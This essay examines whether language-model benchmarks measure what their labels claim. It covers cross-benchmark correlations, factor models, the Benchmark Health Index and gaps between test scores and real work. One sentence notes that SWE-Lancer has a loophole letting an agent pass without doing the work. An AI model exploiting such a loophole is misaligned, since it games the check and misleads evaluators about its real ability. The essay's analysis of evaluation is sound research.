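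The team also used individual answers to check the labels. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the one-parameter model of item response theory twice, first with a single ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict held-out answers better. The team scored the predictions by the chance that a correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one. Separate abilities raised this chance by 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

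Correlations can also reveal that a benchmark measures something other than what its label suggests. BBQ, a test of social bias, might tell a model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This matters because BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

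### Agreement caused by shared design

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks share a format, a source of questions or a flaw. Several of the bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race, so we can compare the effect of topic with the effect of design. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between gender scores from different benchmarks. This suggests that design affected the scores more than topic did.

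Desai and colleagues then tested the effect of the scoring format on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a model judge), the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. With only two formats, model judge and everything else, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and slightly negative for label.

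Those coefficients probably overstate the effect of the judge. Every benchmark with a model judge in this comparison tests refusal, so any two of them have the subject in common as well as the format. The remaining benchmarks mostly test reasoning and comprehension, which models' scores don't clearly separate. The only refusal benchmark without a model judge is more informative. It is multiple-choice, and its results resemble those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests, though it is only one benchmark.

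Shared flaws can have the same effect as a shared format. If two benchmarks draw their questions from Wikipedia, models that remember more of Wikipedia will do better on both, and the scores will agree even if neither requires searching. A model trained on leaked copies of several test sets will do well on all of them. Agreement is stronger evidence when the benchmarks have different sources, formats and graders.

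### Separating abilities from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looks for separate abilities with a *latent factor model*. This kind of model treats scores as the product of a few abilities that nobody can observe directly:

x = Lf + e

For one language model, x is its list of benchmark scores, f is its list of abilities, or *factors*, L contains weights for how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each benchmark. In the invented example, good search benchmarks would have large weights for a "search" ability and small ones for "arithmetic". A computer estimates the weights and abilities from the scores alone, and a person then has to decide what each factor represents.

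BIG-Bench Hard is a set of puzzles and language tests. Across 4,395 open models, scores on 19 of its multiple-choice tasks had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.64. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from a list.

Larger models tend to do better on every benchmark, so Kearns subtracted from each score the value that the model's number of parameters would predict. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size explains some of the agreement, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on the others.

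In a standard factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences the abilities directly. The proposed model also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. In this model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is linked to simple counting and parsing, the second to reasoning and detecting sarcasm, and the third to multi-step problems, such as tracking objects that people keep swapping.

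The curve seems to cause most of this separation. With the curve but without size, the three largest factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each new factor. The results suggest that these tasks involve more than one ability, but they don't show that the single large factor was only a stand-in for size.

The new model also predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing method did, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. But it was more accurate on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

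Whether abilities look separate also depends on which models a researcher compares. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability, with standard deviation G across models, and an unrelated specific ability, with standard deviation S. Two benchmarks that share only the general part have a correlation of

G² / (G² + S²)

If G is 20 points and S is 5, the correlation is 0.94. If the comparison includes only leading models, which differ less in general ability, and G is also 5, the correlation on the same benchmarks is 0.50. A comparison that runs from tiny models to very large ones will therefore make most capability labels look interchangeable. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability.

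Differences between abilities are easier to see among models of similar overall ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. A customer choosing between the two for programming would want the software engineering scores.

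### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rate 158 benchmarks using scores from developers' own reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index has three components:

- **Discrimination** combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread of the middle 80% of scores.
- **Anti-saturation** is the room left above current scores, with more weight on those of stronger models and a small adjustment for the recent trend.
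- **Impact** is the share of models with a reported score, again with more weight on stronger models.

The index measures a model's strength by its win rate against other models on all the other benchmarks. A formula sets the weights of the three components, giving more weight to a component that varies more between benchmarks and overlaps less with the other two. The weights are nearly equal, at 33%, 36% and 32%. They depend only on the statistical pattern of the scores, so they don't show which component matters most to a user.

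| Rank | Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2 | SWE-Lancer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 4 | BrowseComp | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 16 | AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 113 | HumanEval | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 140 | GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 155 | ARC-Challenge | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

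The low ranks are reasonable, since leading models have little room left to improve on GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The high ranks are more worrying, because Humanity's Last Exam contains faulty questions and SWE-Lancer has a loophole that lets an agent pass without doing the work.

Wrong gold answers can raise a benchmark's rating. Suppose models average 80% on a benchmark with a correct key. If a quarter of the gold answers were wrong and no model matched them, the average would fall to 60%. The room above the scores would double from 0.2 to 0.4, which would add about 0.07 to the index, more than the gap between 16th place and 7th. Scores would also be less spread out, which would cancel part of the gain.

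Missing scores cause further problems. Developers choose which results to report, and even AIME 2025 has scores for only 61 of the 117 models. SWE-Lancer's near-perfect discrimination is based on very few models. Its impact score implies that the models with a reported result make up about 3% of the total, weighted by ability. HumanEval has results for four models, and the index counts every pair as separated. Their scores are so close together that 2% of the range is less than the value of one question, so the index treats a one-question difference as real.

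To validate the index, Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated with five still in use for leading models. The first group averaged 0.23 on the index and the second 0.61. This is a weak test, because both the grouping and the index depend partly on headroom and use in recent reports. The index is a convenient way to find benchmarks that still separate models, but it doesn't measure whether benchmarks with the same label agree, so it can't show that any of them measures what its name suggests.

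### Agreement with performance at work

For a company that wants to use an agent, how well benchmark scores match performance on real work matters more than how well they match scores on other benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human jobs and skills, and found that the benchmarks concentrate on areas other than those where most labour and economic value lie. A high average across such benchmarks could therefore poorly predict performance in other occupations, even if every item is sound.

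Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who decide whether to accept changes to the code, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 original patches by people. Some of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed, and the maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had accepted in the past, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion.

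After an adjustment for this, the agents' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests suggested. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest of the five models dated from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

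Epoch AI tried a broader comparison using its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring criteria. A report can meet two-thirds of the criteria and still be unusable, so this average is not the share of tasks the models completed. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

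Hong and colleagues say such gaps arise partly because many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade. Requiring programmatic gold answers contributes to this problem by excluding much of the work people might want an agent to do. A program can calculate a city's population density, but not the right design for a chart or the best plan for a research project.

None of these comparisons shows that benchmarks rank models in the wrong order, since scores can overstate how useful every model is and still put the best one first. Testing whether a benchmark ranks models correctly requires scores for many models on both the benchmark and the work. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and with five the two rankings have to match exactly.

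### No direct test of the table's columns

The most direct test of a comparison table would be a regression across many benchmarks. Researchers would record whether each benchmark has programmatic answers, multi-hop questions, synthetic items and calibrated complexity. They would then measure its quality, for instance by its share of faulty items or how well its scores match performance on real work, and estimate how much each feature contributes to quality after controlling for the benchmark's age, subject and size.

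No published study appears to have done this. The regression by Desai and colleagues comes closest, but its only design feature is the scoring format, and its outcome is agreement between benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks with and without templates, but only for saturation. The Benchmark Health Index could supply an outcome for a similar analysis, although a feature that made questions unanswerable might then look like an advantage.

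Part of the data already exists, because Desai and colleagues have released their scores. Their set includes benchmarks that language models wrote and others built from templates. Someone could label the benchmarks by these features and rerun the analysis, though not for agents.

A larger obstacle is that benchmarks often combine several features. DRBENCHER has all six features in its table, plus a difficulty filter that the table omits, so we can't tell from its results what any one of them contributes. Separating their effects by regression would require many benchmarks with different combinations of features. Researchers need far fewer benchmarks if they change one feature of the same questions at a time, as Tao and colleagues did when they added competing paths to MuSiQue.
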